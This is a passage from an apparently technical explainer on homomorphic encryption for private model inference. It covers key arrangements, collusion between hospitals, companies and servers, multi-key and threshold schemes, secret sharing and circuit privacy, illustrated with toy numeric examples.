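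For neural networks, the evidence comes from a related setting, federated learning. *FLARE* (2025) infers a neural network's type from the size and timing of encrypted Wi-Fi packets. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) reports similar success with encrypted traffic. But participants in federated learning repeatedly send updates for the whole model, so the amount of traffic depends directly on the model's size. In encrypted inference, the client sends only its input and receives only an answer, which should reveal less to an eavesdropper. Even in federated learning, *FLINT* (2026), a study of identifying models from 5G radio signals, found that coarse communication statistics were not enough to distinguish modern model families.

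*InferNet* (2023) uses summaries of a graphics processor's activity instead. It collects 3,600 of these from 90 network architectures on two types of processor and trains a model to recognise the architecture from them. A cloud provider running an encrypted model wouldn't need such an attack, because it already knows every operation it performs. But someone else who can monitor the same machine could use it to learn the architecture too.

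None of these experiments used homomorphic encryption, so they don't show how well the attacks would work on encrypted inference. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack that times homomorphic operations, but it targets the secret key, not the model. Encrypted inference might be easier to analyse than ordinary inference in one respect. The server performs the same operations for every input of a given size, so an attacker can average many measurements without allowing for differences between the inputs.

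## When one party holds two of the three roles

COPSE has three roles, but Malik and colleagues tested it with only two parties. Their encryption library could not combine ciphertexts made under different parties' keys, so one party always had to play two roles. There are three ways to do this:

- A hospital owns both the model and the records, and rents a server to run the model. This is outsourcing.
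- A company runs its own model on its own server, and hospitals send it encrypted records. This is a prediction service.
- A company encrypts its model and sends it to a hospital, which runs it on site. This section calls it a shipped model.

Malik and colleagues timed outsourcing and the prediction service but analysed the shipped model only on paper. Their table of what each role learns uses the four sizes from the previous section: the number of branches (b), the depth (d), the largest number of branches that test any one feature (K), and the padded branch count (q).

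| Arrangement | Server learns | Model owner learns | Data owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing (model owner = data owner) | q, b, d | nothing | nothing |
| Prediction service (server = model owner) | nothing | nothing | K, b |
| Shipped model (server = data owner) | q, b, K, d | nothing | q, b, K |

The table covers only sizes, so it leaves out the votes and labels that a data owner can also read from COPSE's result.

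### Outsourcing

In outsourcing, the hospital generates the keys, encrypts both the model and the records, and decrypts the answers. The server holds only ciphertexts and evaluation keys. Malik and colleagues describe this as the standard arrangement for most applications of homomorphic encryption, and they used it for their main speed tests.

The server can count ciphertexts, so it learns q, b and d. It doesn't learn K, because the hospital copies its own features and doesn't need to tell the server how many copies to expect. The server could work out K from q if it knew the number of features, but a hospital using its own model has no reason to publish its feature list. In the example tree, where q is 6, the server can't tell whether the model has two features and K = 3, three features and K = 2, or six features and K = 1.

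When the data owner also owns the model, the server has nothing private to leak to that party. Some of the hardest problems in encrypted inference also disappear, because the recipient of the answers already has the model. Otherwise, noise in an answer can carry traces of the model, and someone who receives enough answers may be able to copy it.

The hospital's reason for wanting this arrangement is less clear. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) points out that a client who is allowed to hold the model can run it locally without cryptography. The example tree needs at most three comparisons in plaintext, which is far less work than encrypting a record. Outsourcing is more plausible when the model is too large for the hospital's machines and encrypting the inputs is easier than running the model.

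### Prediction services

In a prediction service, the hospital generates the keys, sends encrypted records and decrypts the results. The company leaves its model in plaintext. The hospital learns K when it prepares its record and b when it decrypts the result.

COPSE runs about 1.4 times as fast with a plaintext model because multiplying a ciphertext by a known number is faster than multiplying two ciphertexts. In the example tree, this speeds up 21 multiplications, 6 for the reshuffling matrix and 15 for the level matrices. But the server still has to perform 21 rotations, and it still has to multiply ciphertexts to combine the levels, because those values depend on the patient's record. This probably explains why the gain isn't larger.

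In most encrypted neural networks, one party holds two of the three roles. *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014), an early proposal, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a cloud service to predict whether a patient will be readmitted. Machine learning as a service, according to the paper, separates the data owner, the model owner and the provider of computing power. In the paper's protocol, however, the cloud both holds the trained network and provides the computing power.

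The arrangement is popular partly for commercial reasons. A company that has trained a model often wants to sell predictions without giving the model away, and Xie and colleagues mention that it can charge for each one. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* notes that handing over the weights "creates a different service". If the company won't hand them over, a client with a DNA sequence can reveal the sequence, go without the prediction or accept slow encrypted inference.

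There are technical reasons too. An ordinary scheme with one key pair is enough, because only the record needs encrypting. A server that can read the model can also skip unnecessary work. *EI-DDLGN* (Yassin, Sayed and Taha, 2026) demonstrates this with networks of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and applies one of 16 functions, such as AND or OR. In the encryption scheme the paper uses, ten of these functions require bootstrapping, the slow procedure that reduces noise. The other six only copy a bit, flip it or output a constant, so the server can skip bootstrapping for them.

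The server can save more time by looking at how the gates connect. If one gate always outputs 1, an AND gate that combines this output with an encrypted bit returns that bit, so the server can copy it and skip the bootstrapping. If the model were encrypted, the server wouldn't know which gates it could skip. It would have to select every gate's output from an encrypted truth table with four entries.

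On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network of this kind ran 13.4 times as fast as a more conventional one with the same accuracy. The plaintext model accounts for only part of that gain, because the network also uses logic gates instead of weighted sums. The shortcuts also make the running time depend on the model, which might help a client learn about it. Yassin and colleagues exclude timing attacks and model confidentiality from their security claims.

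Encrypting the weights in a prediction service would hide them from neither party, because the server already knows them and the client could decrypt them. This is true of Xie and colleagues' theoretical construction, which replaces the network's constants with encrypted versions that the server can make with the client's public key.

### Who decrypts the answer from a shipped model?

Shipping the encrypted model to the hospital lets the hospital keep its records on site. The hospital also doesn't need to encrypt the records, because it can combine their plaintext values with the encrypted model.

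A client can save a lot of computing time by running the encrypted model itself instead of encrypting its input for a server. *EP-HDC* (2025) tests this on a classifier that turns each input into a very long vector and compares it with a stored vector for each class. The client's computing time was on average 9.1 times shorter when it ran the encrypted model. Encrypting a large image took longer than encoding it and running the whole classifier on encrypted parameters. These times exclude any wait for someone else to decrypt the answer.

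Malik and colleagues don't specify who holds the secret key, and both obvious choices cause problems. If the hospital holds it, the hospital can decrypt the eight ciphertexts that contain the thresholds and read off (6, 8, 0, 3, 1, 7). It can also decrypt the matrices and masks and rebuild the whole tree. The table lists only sizes for this arrangement, so it can't apply to a hospital that holds the key.

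Now suppose the company holds the key. The hospital runs the model but can't read the result, so it must ask the company to decrypt it. For the record x = 0 and y = 5, the company would see (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), with the 1 at leaf L4. A record reaches L4 only if y is more than 3 and at most 7. The company therefore learns the classification and a range for one of the patient's measurements. In a forest, every tree would give it another range, and together the ranges could give a fairly close estimate of the measurement.

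But Malik and colleagues list nothing as revealed to the model owner. For that to be true, the hospital has to hide the result before the company decrypts it. It can do this by XORing the encrypted result with random bits, called a mask:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Result, still encrypted | 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Hospital's random mask | 1 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Masked result, which the company decrypts | 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
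| Result after the hospital removes the mask | 0 0 0 0 1 0 |

The company doesn't know the mask, so any result could have produced the bits it sees. *EncFormer* uses the same method in a prediction service, where the client holds the key. The server adds random values to intermediate results before the client decrypts them, so the client doesn't see the real ones.

The hospital needs a new mask for every query. If it used the same one twice, the company could XOR the two masked results and the mask would cancel out. The company would then know whether the two records had reached the same leaf.

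The hospital also has to hide the noise, which a mask leaves unchanged. In the toy scheme from the first section, doubling an encrypted 4 raised the noise from 3 to 6. Suppose the 4 is one of the company's weights and the 2 is a value from the patient's record. The company made the original ciphertext, so it knows the noise was 3. When it finds noise of 6 in the returned ciphertext, it can tell that the hospital multiplied by 2, even if the mask hides the message completely. So the hospital must add enough fresh noise to hide the increase. In a prediction service, the company has to hide the noise instead, because the client has the key.

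### Masking can expose the model

Masking protects the hospital, but it also keeps the company from knowing what it is decrypting. A semi-honest hospital will send only results, but a malicious one could mask a piece of the encrypted model and send that instead.

The hospital wouldn't need many requests. The encrypted example tree contains 186 bits: 48 for the thresholds, 30 for the reshuffling matrix, 90 for the level matrices and 18 for the masks that belong to the model. A ciphertext has thousands of slots, so the hospital could use rotations to collect all 186 bits in one ciphertext, mask them and have the company decrypt the entire model at once.

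Even if the company returned only six slots per request, as many as a real result has, 31 requests would be enough, and they would look exactly like requests for 31 patients. To prevent this, the company would need proof that each ciphertext came from running the model on a record.

A shipped model also reveals more about the tree's shape than a prediction service does, even if the hospital is honest. In Malik and colleagues' table, the server learns d but the data owner does not. The hospital is both, so it learns everything that either role learns, including all four sizes.

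For the example tree, learning d as well as b and K cuts the number of candidates from 840 to 120. (This ignores the codebook, which would narrow both numbers further.)

### Giving the answer to the model owner

A shipped model is much easier to protect if the model owner is the one who wants the answer. *Secure Decision Forest Evaluation* (Bettaieb, Bidoux and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol for this case. Its main example is continuous authentication, in which a company needs to know whether the person using a device is its real owner, and the private data on how that person types and swipes is on the device.

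The company holds the key and sends its encrypted model to the device in advance. To encrypt the model, it first lists the paths in each tree that lead to an "accept" leaf. Then, for every comparison on a path, it encrypts one bit for each value the feature could take. The bit is 0 if that value passes the comparison and 1 if it fails. With 4-bit features, that makes 16 ciphertexts per comparison. For each comparison, the device picks the ciphertext that matches its own value, then adds up the chosen ciphertexts along each path. If the total is 0, the record passed every comparison on that path.

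The example tree can illustrate this if "ill" counts as "accept". Leaves L1 and L4 have that label, and the record is again x = 0 and y = 5:

| Path | Comparisons | Encrypted bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To L1 | y ≤ 3, x ≤ 6, y > 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| To L4 | y > 3, y ≤ 7 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Before sending the totals to the company, the device multiplies each one by a random nonzero number to hide how many comparisons failed. The 1 might become 58, while the 0 stays 0. The device also shuffles the paths, so the company can't tell which leaf the record reached. The company decrypts a 0 and a 58 in random order and learns only that one path succeeded.

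In a forest, a record can follow at most one successful path in each tree, so the number of zeros is the number of trees that voted to accept. Bettaieb and colleagues declare this count as leakage and argue that it is useful in their application because it indicates how confident the forest is. Their proof gives the count to the simulator, which encrypts that many zeros and fills the remaining places with random values.

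The device never learns the answer from the protocol, but it has to know which feature each comparison in the model uses, and it can count the paths. The company can hide the features by adding dummy comparisons that always pass. These make the encrypted model larger but don't slow the exchange of messages, because the device sends one ciphertext per path. For a forest with 100 paths, that is 6.4 kilobytes per check.

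This protocol is weak because the device controls the computation. A thief could ignore the model, encrypt a row of zeros with the company's public key and pass every check.

Bettaieb and colleagues designed a second protocol to prevent this. The company gives each path a secret sign, so the device doesn't know whether an output will count for or against it. The company then needs to know which path each total belongs to, so the device can no longer shuffle the totals. Instead, the device masks them before the company decrypts them. The two sides then use a garbled circuit, a method for computing on both parties' secret inputs, to turn each total into a vote encrypted under the device's key.

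Finally, the company adds up the votes, masks the sum as well, and asks the device to decrypt it. If the sum is 24, the company might add 300 and multiply by 7. The device decrypts 2,268, and the company reverses the two steps to get 24. If the device returns any other number, the reversed result will almost certainly fall outside the range of possible totals, because the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number.

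A thief can still guess. For a forest with 120 paths and a threshold of 20, Bettaieb and colleagues estimate that random guesses would pass about 3 percent of the time, which they consider reasonable compared with the usual accuracy of such models. This is less reassuring if the thief can keep trying, because about 25 attempts would give an even chance of passing at least once, and the guesses that passed would keep working until the company changed the signs.

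A system can also allow either party to receive the answer. *Pretzel* (2016) describes an email system in which the recipient's software decrypts each message and then works with the email provider to run a function such as spam filtering. The function determines which of them gets the result.

### Giving the answer to someone else

*Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (Allison and colleagues, 2025) encrypts a model to protect its training data. The paper studies transfer learning, in which a developer takes a general network and retrains its last layer or two on a small set of new examples. If there are only a few examples, the retrained weights can reveal them.

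The attacker trains 2.56 million small classifiers on known images, then trains another network to reconstruct a training image from a classifier's weights. For one set of digit classifiers, each trained on ten images, this network produced a close match to a training image 44.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent by chance.

The usual defence is to add noise during training. To stop the attack, Allison and colleagues had to add enough noise to reduce accuracy by more than 30 percentage points for classifiers trained with ten images, and by slightly more than 10 points for those trained with 40.

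They propose encrypting the retrained weights instead, which doesn't reduce accuracy. The input stays in plaintext, so whoever runs the network can do most of the computation without encryption. In their digit experiments, the retrained part is a single layer with 2,570 parameters. Running such a layer only requires multiplying encrypted weights by known numbers and adding up the results, which is one of the least compute-intensive operations in homomorphic encryption.

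The output remains encrypted, and only a trusted party with the secret key can read the classification. This is essential because some reconstruction attacks need only a classifier's outputs, so the training data could still leak if the person running the network received the answers. The scheme might suit a camera that looks for certain people and reports to a security office. It wouldn't suit a hospital that wanted to classify its own patients, unless the hospital was the trusted party, in which case it could also decrypt the weights.

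### What a merger changes

When one party holds two roles, nothing has to be hidden between them, which usually saves work. A prediction service that runs its own model doesn't have to encrypt the model, and a hospital that runs a model shipped to it doesn't have to encrypt its records. But the party also sees everything that both roles see, which is dangerous if it holds both someone else's encrypted secret and the key that decrypts it.

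Malik and colleagues' analysis supports this rule. In their version with three separate parties, the model owner and data owner share a key pair, so a server and a data owner who collude learn everything about the model. A hospital with a shipped model is also both server and data owner, and it has the same ciphertexts, but if only the company can decrypt them, the hospital learns only four sizes, according to the table.

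The rule is easy to follow in outsourcing and prediction services, because the party that wants the answer can safely hold the key. With a shipped model, that party usually must not have the key, so the company has to decrypt answers without seeing them and trust that what it is decrypting is in fact an answer.

The rule covers secrecy but not whether the computation is done honestly. In a prediction service, the client supplies a record but doesn't control what happens to it. With a shipped model, the data owner also does the computing, so it can make up the result. A hospital classifying its own patients has no reason to fake the result, but a thief with a stolen phone does.

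## Collusion, and how keys are divided among three parties

Now suppose that the diagnostics company, the hospital and the cloud provider are three separate organisations. Two of them can still pool what they have, and what they can learn by doing so depends on how the system divides the keys.

### One key pair for both owners

In the three-party version of COPSE, the company and the hospital share one key pair. Malik and colleagues analyse three cases:

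| Who colludes | Server learns | Model owner learns | Data owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | q, b, d, K | nothing | K, b |
| Server and model owner | everything | everything | K, b |
| Server and data owner | everything | nothing | everything |

When nobody colludes, each owner has a key that would decrypt the other's ciphertexts but never receives those ciphertexts. The provider has all the ciphertexts but no key. It learns K as well as the other three sizes because it passes K from the company to the hospital.

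The provider can break this arrangement with one message, by forwarding the encrypted model to the hospital or the encrypted records to the company.

Malik and colleagues call it "unreasonable" to run the protocol this way with three parties, because it is hard to convince each owner that the other is not colluding with the server. In this example, the hospital has particular reason to worry because the company chose the provider and pays it.

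The company only needs the public key to encrypt its model, so the hospital can keep the secret key to itself. The company and the provider then can't read the records, even if they collude, but the hospital and the provider can still collude to read the model.

If the model owner holds the only secret key, collusion with the server can expose the users' data instead. *A Pervasive, Efficient and Private Future* (Nguyen, Budzys and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for classifying heart disease from electrocardiograms. To save bandwidth, each user encrypts data with a fast conventional cipher and sends the cipher's key under homomorphic encryption. If the server passed these uploads to the model owner, the model owner could decrypt a user's cipher key and read everything the user had encrypted with it.

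Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that collusion could undermine this version, so they present a second one in which neither owner has the key. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the server's processor, generates the keys, decrypts each answer and re-encrypts it for the recipient. *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) uses the same idea, with both owners encrypting under the sealed area's public key. This stops collusion only as long as no secrets leak from the hardware, and Liu and Zhang leave side-channel attacks on it out of scope.

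These differences get little attention in some work on encrypted inference. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats the choice between an encrypted and an unencrypted model as ultimately affecting only latency. That is true of its algorithms, but a third-party model owner would also need to know who could decrypt the encrypted model.

### A ciphertext that needs two keys

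Multi-key encryption lets each owner keep its own secret key. A ciphertext that combines the two owners' data has three parts, and both keys are necessary to decrypt it:

c0 + c1·s1 + c2·s2 = message + noise

The toy scheme from the first section shows how this works. Arithmetic wraps around at 1000, and digits are scaled up by 100. The hospital's key is s1 = 7, and its encryption of 4 is (219, 312). The company's key is s2 = 12, and its encryption of 3 is (938, 530), because 938 + 530·12 = 7298, which wraps to 298, close to 3·100.

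The server first puts both ciphertexts into the three-part form by adding a zero in the place of the missing key. Then it adds them:

| | c0 | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's 4 | 219 | 312 | 0 |
| Company's 3 | 938 | 0 | 530 |
| Sum | 157 | 312 | 530 |

Neither owner needs to show its key to anyone. The company computes 530·12, which wraps to 360, adds a little noise, say 4, and sends 364 to the hospital. This is its partial decryption. The hospital computes 312·7, which wraps to 184, and adds everything up: 157 + 184 + 364 = 705. It rounds this to 700 and reads 7. (As in encryption, the noise protects the key. The next section explains why the usual small amount isn't enough.)

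Only the company sends a partial decryption, so only the hospital learns the answer. If the hospital also sent its partial decryption, 184, to the company, the company could work out the answer, 7.

Multiplication is harder because the product of a ciphertext under s1 and one under s2 contains a term that depends on s1·s2, and nobody knows both keys. In an ordinary scheme, the key holder publishes an evaluation key that lets the server turn such a product back into a normal ciphertext. The main technical contribution of Chen and colleagues is a fast way to do this with two or more keys. Each owner publishes a public key and an evaluation key, and the server combines one owner's public key with the other's evaluation key. The owners don't have to talk to each other, but they must generate their keys from the same public random values.

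### From upload to answer

Chen and colleagues built the first working multi-key system for packed ciphertexts and used it to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. Their network has one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. The protocol has four steps:

1. The model owner encrypts the trained network under its own key and uploads it. This takes 236 milliseconds, and the ciphertexts come to 18.5 megabytes. The model owner only has to do this once.
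2. The data owner encrypts an image under its own key, which takes 31 milliseconds, and uploads a single ciphertext of 1.75 megabytes.
3. The server runs the network and produces one ciphertext that needs both keys.
4. The model owner sends its partial decryption to the data owner, who completes the decryption and reads the scores for the ten digits.

The third step took about 1.8 seconds on one thread of a laptop. The convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer took about 80 percent of that time. Accuracy was about 98.4 percent, the same as without encryption.

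This was a good result in 2019. Chen and colleagues compare it with CryptoNets, an early single-key system that took 570 seconds to return a prediction, though it could process many images at once. E2DM encrypted both the model and the image, but it took 28.59 seconds and relied on a trusted authority to hold the secret key. Gazelle took 0.03 seconds, but it required both parties to stay online and exchange messages for every layer.

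Encrypted inference has since been extended to much larger models, such as the language models that Cerium runs, but with a single key. A 2023 paper by Kim, Song and colleagues made Chen and colleagues' multi-key scheme faster and reduced its noise, according to *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Wu, Sun and colleagues also note that the US standards agency NIST has named multi-key and threshold encryption as promising candidates for standardisation.

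A second key still makes multiplication slower. With the settings for the digit network, Chen and colleagues measured 59 milliseconds for a multiplication under one key and 165 milliseconds under two. They warn that the single-key figure is only a rough reference point.

### Does separating the keys stop collusion?

Chen and colleagues argue that their protocol doesn't need to assume that the parties won't collude. Even if the server colludes with one owner, they can't learn the other owner's input, because the encryption is semantically secure.

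This argument is incomplete. Semantic security protects a ciphertext from someone who sees only that ciphertext, but here the colluding parties also see a partial decryption that the other owner made with its secret key. The proof has to cover the partial decryption too.

Wu and colleagues show how this can go wrong when a system only adds ciphertexts, as in federated learning, where a server adds up model updates from many participants. In the toy example, the company's 3 was originally encrypted as (938, 530), and its partial decryption was 364. Anyone who has seen both can compute 938 + 364 = 1302, which wraps to 302, and recover the company's 3.

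With two participants, the attack reveals nothing new, since the hospital could subtract its own 4 from the total of 7. With ten, subtraction would reveal only the sum of the other nine inputs, but the attack reveals each one separately. It works even when everyone follows the protocol. Adding more noise to the partial decryptions doesn't prevent it, because noise small enough to keep the total readable also leaves the individual inputs readable.

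The cause is the zeros in the table above. The hospital's key plays no part in decrypting the company's row, so the company's partial decryption is enough to reveal it. Wu and colleagues fix this by adding encrypted random masks that fill in the zeros and cancel out only when everyone's partial decryptions are combined. In their federated learning tests, the masks less than doubled running time and communication.

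The attack does not apply directly to the digit network. There the server multiplies the image by the weights, so the part that the model owner partially decrypts is no longer the part it uploaded. But a company that used the same scheme to add up contributions from several hospitals would be vulnerable to it.

For inference, separate keys protect each owner from a semi-honest server that colludes with the other owner, provided that the partial decryptions contain enough noise. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) agree that the protocol withstands this kind of collusion but show that a malicious server can bypass the protection by returning the encrypted model in place of the answer.

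### A joint key agreed in advance

In threshold encryption, the owners create one joint key before they encrypt anything, and each holds a share of the secret part. If the hospital's share is 7 and the company's is 12, the joint secret key is their sum, 19, but nobody computes that number.

The hospital and the company can make the joint public key by adding their own public keys. A public key in this scheme is an encryption of zero, and both owners use the same second number, say 150. The hospital's first number is −150·7 plus noise of 1, which wraps to 951. The company's is −150·12 plus noise of 2, which wraps to 202. Their sum wraps to 153, the same number that a key of 19 and noise of 3 would give. So (153, 150) is a valid public key for 19.

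Ciphertexts under the joint key have the usual two parts. For example, (773, 312) encrypts 7. To decrypt it, the hospital computes 312·7, which wraps to 184. The company computes 312·12, which wraps to 744, and adds noise of 3 to get 747. The total is 773 + 184 + 747 = 1704, which wraps to 704, so the message is 7.

According to Wu and colleagues, threshold schemes are usually about as fast as single-key ones and faster than multi-key ones. However, the group is fixed from the start. A company that serves 100 hospitals would need a different joint key with each of them and upload 100 encrypted copies of its model. With multi-key encryption, it uploads one copy, and a new hospital can join at any time.

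Some systems require only t of the N key holders to take part in decryption. Decryption can then go ahead if one of them is offline, but any t of them can also collude to decrypt everything. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning a shared model, is designed to protect its participants when the server colludes with up to t − 1 of them.

### Forests with many model owners

A forest can also combine trees from several companies. Aloufi and Hu (2019), in *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys*, give the example of credit agencies that could assess a customer together but don't want to show each other their models. If there are N model owners and P clients, the two standard approaches both become expensive:

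| Approach | Encrypted copies of each model | Keys per ciphertext during computation |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold encryption | P | 1 joint key |
| Multi-key encryption | 1 | N + 1 |
| Aloufi and Hu | 1 | 2 |

Aloufi and Hu combine a joint key for the model owners with a separate key for each client. The model owners rarely change, so they set up their joint key once and encrypt their trees under it. When a client sends a record, the server extends the ciphertexts to both keys and evaluates every tree. It then counts the votes under encryption, so the client should receive only the winning label, whereas in COPSE it would receive each tree's vote. Aloufi and Hu leave out the details of the counting step.

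To decrypt the label, the server sends one part of the result to all the model owners. Each uses its share of the joint key to make a partial decryption and adds a lot of noise to it. The server adds up the partial decryptions and sends the total to the client, which finishes the decryption with its own key.

Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest how much time the combination could save, although they used a different scheme. With seven model owners and one client, pure multi-key encryption would involve eight keys. In their tests, a multiplication under eight keys took 1,845 milliseconds, 11 times as long as under two keys.

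The combination also protects everyone fairly well against collusion. If the server colludes with all but one of the model owners, they still can't read the remaining owner's tree, because they lack that owner's share of the joint key. Even all the model owners together can't read the client's record, because it is encrypted under the client's key. However, every model owner has to be online for every query.

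Aloufi and Hu also suggest that a trusted party could generate the joint key and hand out the shares to speed up setup. This seems to weaken security more than the small trade-off they describe, because the trusted party could read every model if it kept the key and colluded with the server.

An owner is protected from everyone else only if decryption requires a key share that it alone holds. In *slytHErin* (2023), for example, several model providers can create a joint key, and all of them must help decrypt the client's result. If the client encrypts its record under that key without holding a share, and the server gives the encrypted record to the providers, they can decrypt it together.

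*Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2024) covers the reverse situation. Several clients each hold some of the features in a record, such as a hospital with test results and a pharmacy with prescriptions, and they share a joint key. Each client's features stay secret even if all the others collude. But if the model is also encrypted under the clients' key, which the protocol allows, all the clients together could decrypt it with the server's help.

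In this protocol, a separate coordinator receives the answer. Each client uses its key share to help convert the result into a ciphertext under the coordinator's key. If the clients sent ordinary partial decryptions instead, an eavesdropper who collected them all could add them up and read the answer.

### Secret-sharing among several servers

The owners can also avoid homomorphic encryption by splitting every number among several servers. Suppose that one of the company's weights is 7. The company picks two random numbers from 0 to 15, say 3 and 9, and chooses a third, 11, so that the three add up to 7 when arithmetic wraps around at 16. These numbers are called shares. The company gives two of them to each of three servers:

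- Server A gets 3 and 9.
- Server B gets 9 and 11.
- Server C gets 11 and 3.

Server A's two shares add up to 12, but the missing share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, so the weight could also be any of these. Server A therefore learns nothing about the weight, however much computing power it has. Any two servers together have all three shares and can add them up to get 7.

To add two secrets, each server adds the shares it holds. Multiplication is the reason for giving each server two shares. Suppose that the hospital has split the number 2 into 5, 6 and 7 in the same way. Multiplying (3 + 9 + 11) by (5 + 6 + 7) gives nine small products, and for each of them some server knows both factors:

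| Server | Products it computes | Total, wrapped at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3·5 + 3·6 + 9·5 | 14 |
| B | 9·6 + 9·7 + 11·6 | 7 |
| C | 11·7 + 11·5 + 3·7 | 9 |

The totals add up to 30, which wraps to 14, the correct product of 7 and 2. Each server then disguises its total by adding a random number and sends it to a neighbour, so every server again holds two of the three shares. The random numbers add up to zero, so they don't change the result. At the end, the servers send their shares of the answer to the hospital.

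*PraxiMLP* (2025) divides its shares among three parties in this way but uses real numbers instead of whole numbers that wrap around. This weakens the guarantee because a real number can't be picked so that all values are equally likely, so two shares may reveal something about the size of the secret. The paper's definition of security allows this as long as the range of possible values is infinite or too large to search.

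The servers still know the type and size of each layer because they carry out every operation. They may know the sizes more exactly than a server that works with packed ciphertexts, because a list of shares has one entry for each value unless the company pads it.

Dividing the keys doesn't hide the model's shape. A multi-key version of COPSE with the same layout would still reveal q, b and d. It would also reveal whose data the server was combining, because every multi-key ciphertext comes with a list of the keys needed to decrypt it.

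### The case for and against trusting servers not to collude

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that secret-sharing protocols are fast and take the work away from the owners, who can go offline after uploading their shares. But the servers have to exchange messages throughout the computation, and the owners have to trust that no two servers will collude.

That trust may be reasonable if the servers belong to well-known organisations. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) assumes that clients may collude with each other but that the server will not join them. It argues that large organisations usually run such servers and that regulators watch these organisations much more closely than individual, possibly anonymous clients. The owners can also choose servers that have little to gain from colluding. A cloud company probably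 has little use for one hospital's records, whereas the hospital might well want its own copy of the model so that it no longer has to pay to use it.

Aloufi, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys*, point out that a protocol has to prevent passive attacks rather than rely on detecting them. If a hacker breaks into two of the three servers, or one company buys another, the effect is the same as if the operators had agreed to collude. The damage can't be undone, because the two servers can combine old shares years later.

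Contracts and regulation may deter operators from colluding, but they offer little protection against a hacker. Separate keys are therefore safer for data that stays sensitive for decades, such as a genome, even if they are slower.

A system can sometimes drop the assumption that the parties don't collude with little loss of privacy. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* also considers a server that colludes with clients. One of its algorithms gives the same privacy guarantees in that case, except that the colluding parties directly learn which honest clients took part.

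In other systems, privacy depends on one party not colluding. *Global Outlier Detection in a Federated Learning Setting with Isolation Forest* (2024) uses two servers to find unusual records in data from several clients. The main server learns nothing extra by colluding with the auxiliary server, and neither do clients that collude with the auxiliary server. But if the main server colludes with even one client, they can reconstruct the whole dataset, though they can't tell which client each record came from. The paper identifies the need to trust the main server as the method's main limitation.

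*SenseCrypt* (2025), another system for federated learning, assumes that clients won't give their private keys to the server or to each other. To deal with clients that collude, it proposes using two servers, one to hand out keys and the other to decrypt. The clients still have to trust the two servers not to collude.

### What each coalition gains

The following table compares the three designs when everyone is semi-honest and partial decryptions contain enough noise. It leaves out the model's shape, which the servers know in every case.

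| Coalition | One key pair shared by both owners | Separate keys or a joint key | Shares on three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and model owner | The records and answers | Nothing about the records | Nothing about the records |
| Server and data owner | The whole model | Nothing about the model beyond what the answers reveal | Nothing about the model beyond what the answers reveal |
| Two computing servers | Nothing, because neither has a key | Nothing, because neither has a key | The model, the records and the answers |

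In the first two designs, "two computing servers" means that the provider splits the work between two machines or that the owners hire a second provider. Either arrangement is dangerous only with secret-sharing, which is also the only design that could expose all of the owners' private information even if neither owner does anything wrong.

The company could run one of the three servers itself, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because the other two would still have all three shares between them. If each server had only one share, all three would have to collude, so a company that ran one of them would be safe. But multiplication would then need a different method, usually one that takes more computation or communication, because no server would have both factors of a product such as 3·6.

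### What no division of keys can prevent

Any party can share the information it is supposed to have. The hospital receives the classifications, so it can send them to the company, publish them or sell them to the company's competitor. It can also include the records they belong to. No encryption scheme can stop this, because the hospital needs to read the classifications to use them.

Colluding parties can also work out another party's secret from the answer and their own inputs. Suppose three hospitals compute their total number of patients with a rare disease, and the answer is 12. If the first two hospitals had 4 and 3, they can subtract these from the total and learn that the third had 5. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Homomorphic Adversarial Networks* (2024) notes that, for this reason, multi-key systems for federated learning typically can't protect a participant if all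 the others collude. These systems work only when at least two participants are honest, and even then the others learn the sum of the honest participants' inputs.

The outlier detection system has a similar limit. It gives every client the full list of scores without showing whose records they belong to. If all the clients but one collude, they can remove their own scores from the list and tell which ones belong to the last client.

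Inference on a record whose features are split among several clients also carries this risk. In Chen, Ju and colleagues' protocol, encryption protects one client's features from all the other clients. But if the coordinator colludes with those clients, together they know the model's output and every feature except that client's. If they also have some idea of how the model behaves, they may be able to narrow down the missing values.

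Designers can reduce the problem by decrypting less. *HE-OFT* uses the total number of training examples in each class across all participants. If the system decrypted those totals, all the participants but one could together subtract their own counts and learn how many examples of each class the last one had. The server therefore computes with the totals while they are encrypted, so nobody sees them.

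## What the noise in a returned ciphertext reveals about the model

When the company runs its model on its own server and the hospital holds the only secret key, the hospital can read both the answer and the noise in the returned ciphertext. The company's weights affect that noise, so the hospital can sometimes infer the weights from it.

If a scheme has circuit privacy, the key holder can learn only the result from a returned ciphertext, and nothing more about the model from its noise. Semantic security doesn't guarantee this, because it only covers attackers without the secret key. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2022) defines circuit privacy using an attacker who has the secret key and the original ciphertexts. The attacker receives either the server's real ciphertext or one that a simulator made from the keys and the result. The scheme is circuit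 private if no efficient attacker can tell which one it received.

### Two weights from one query

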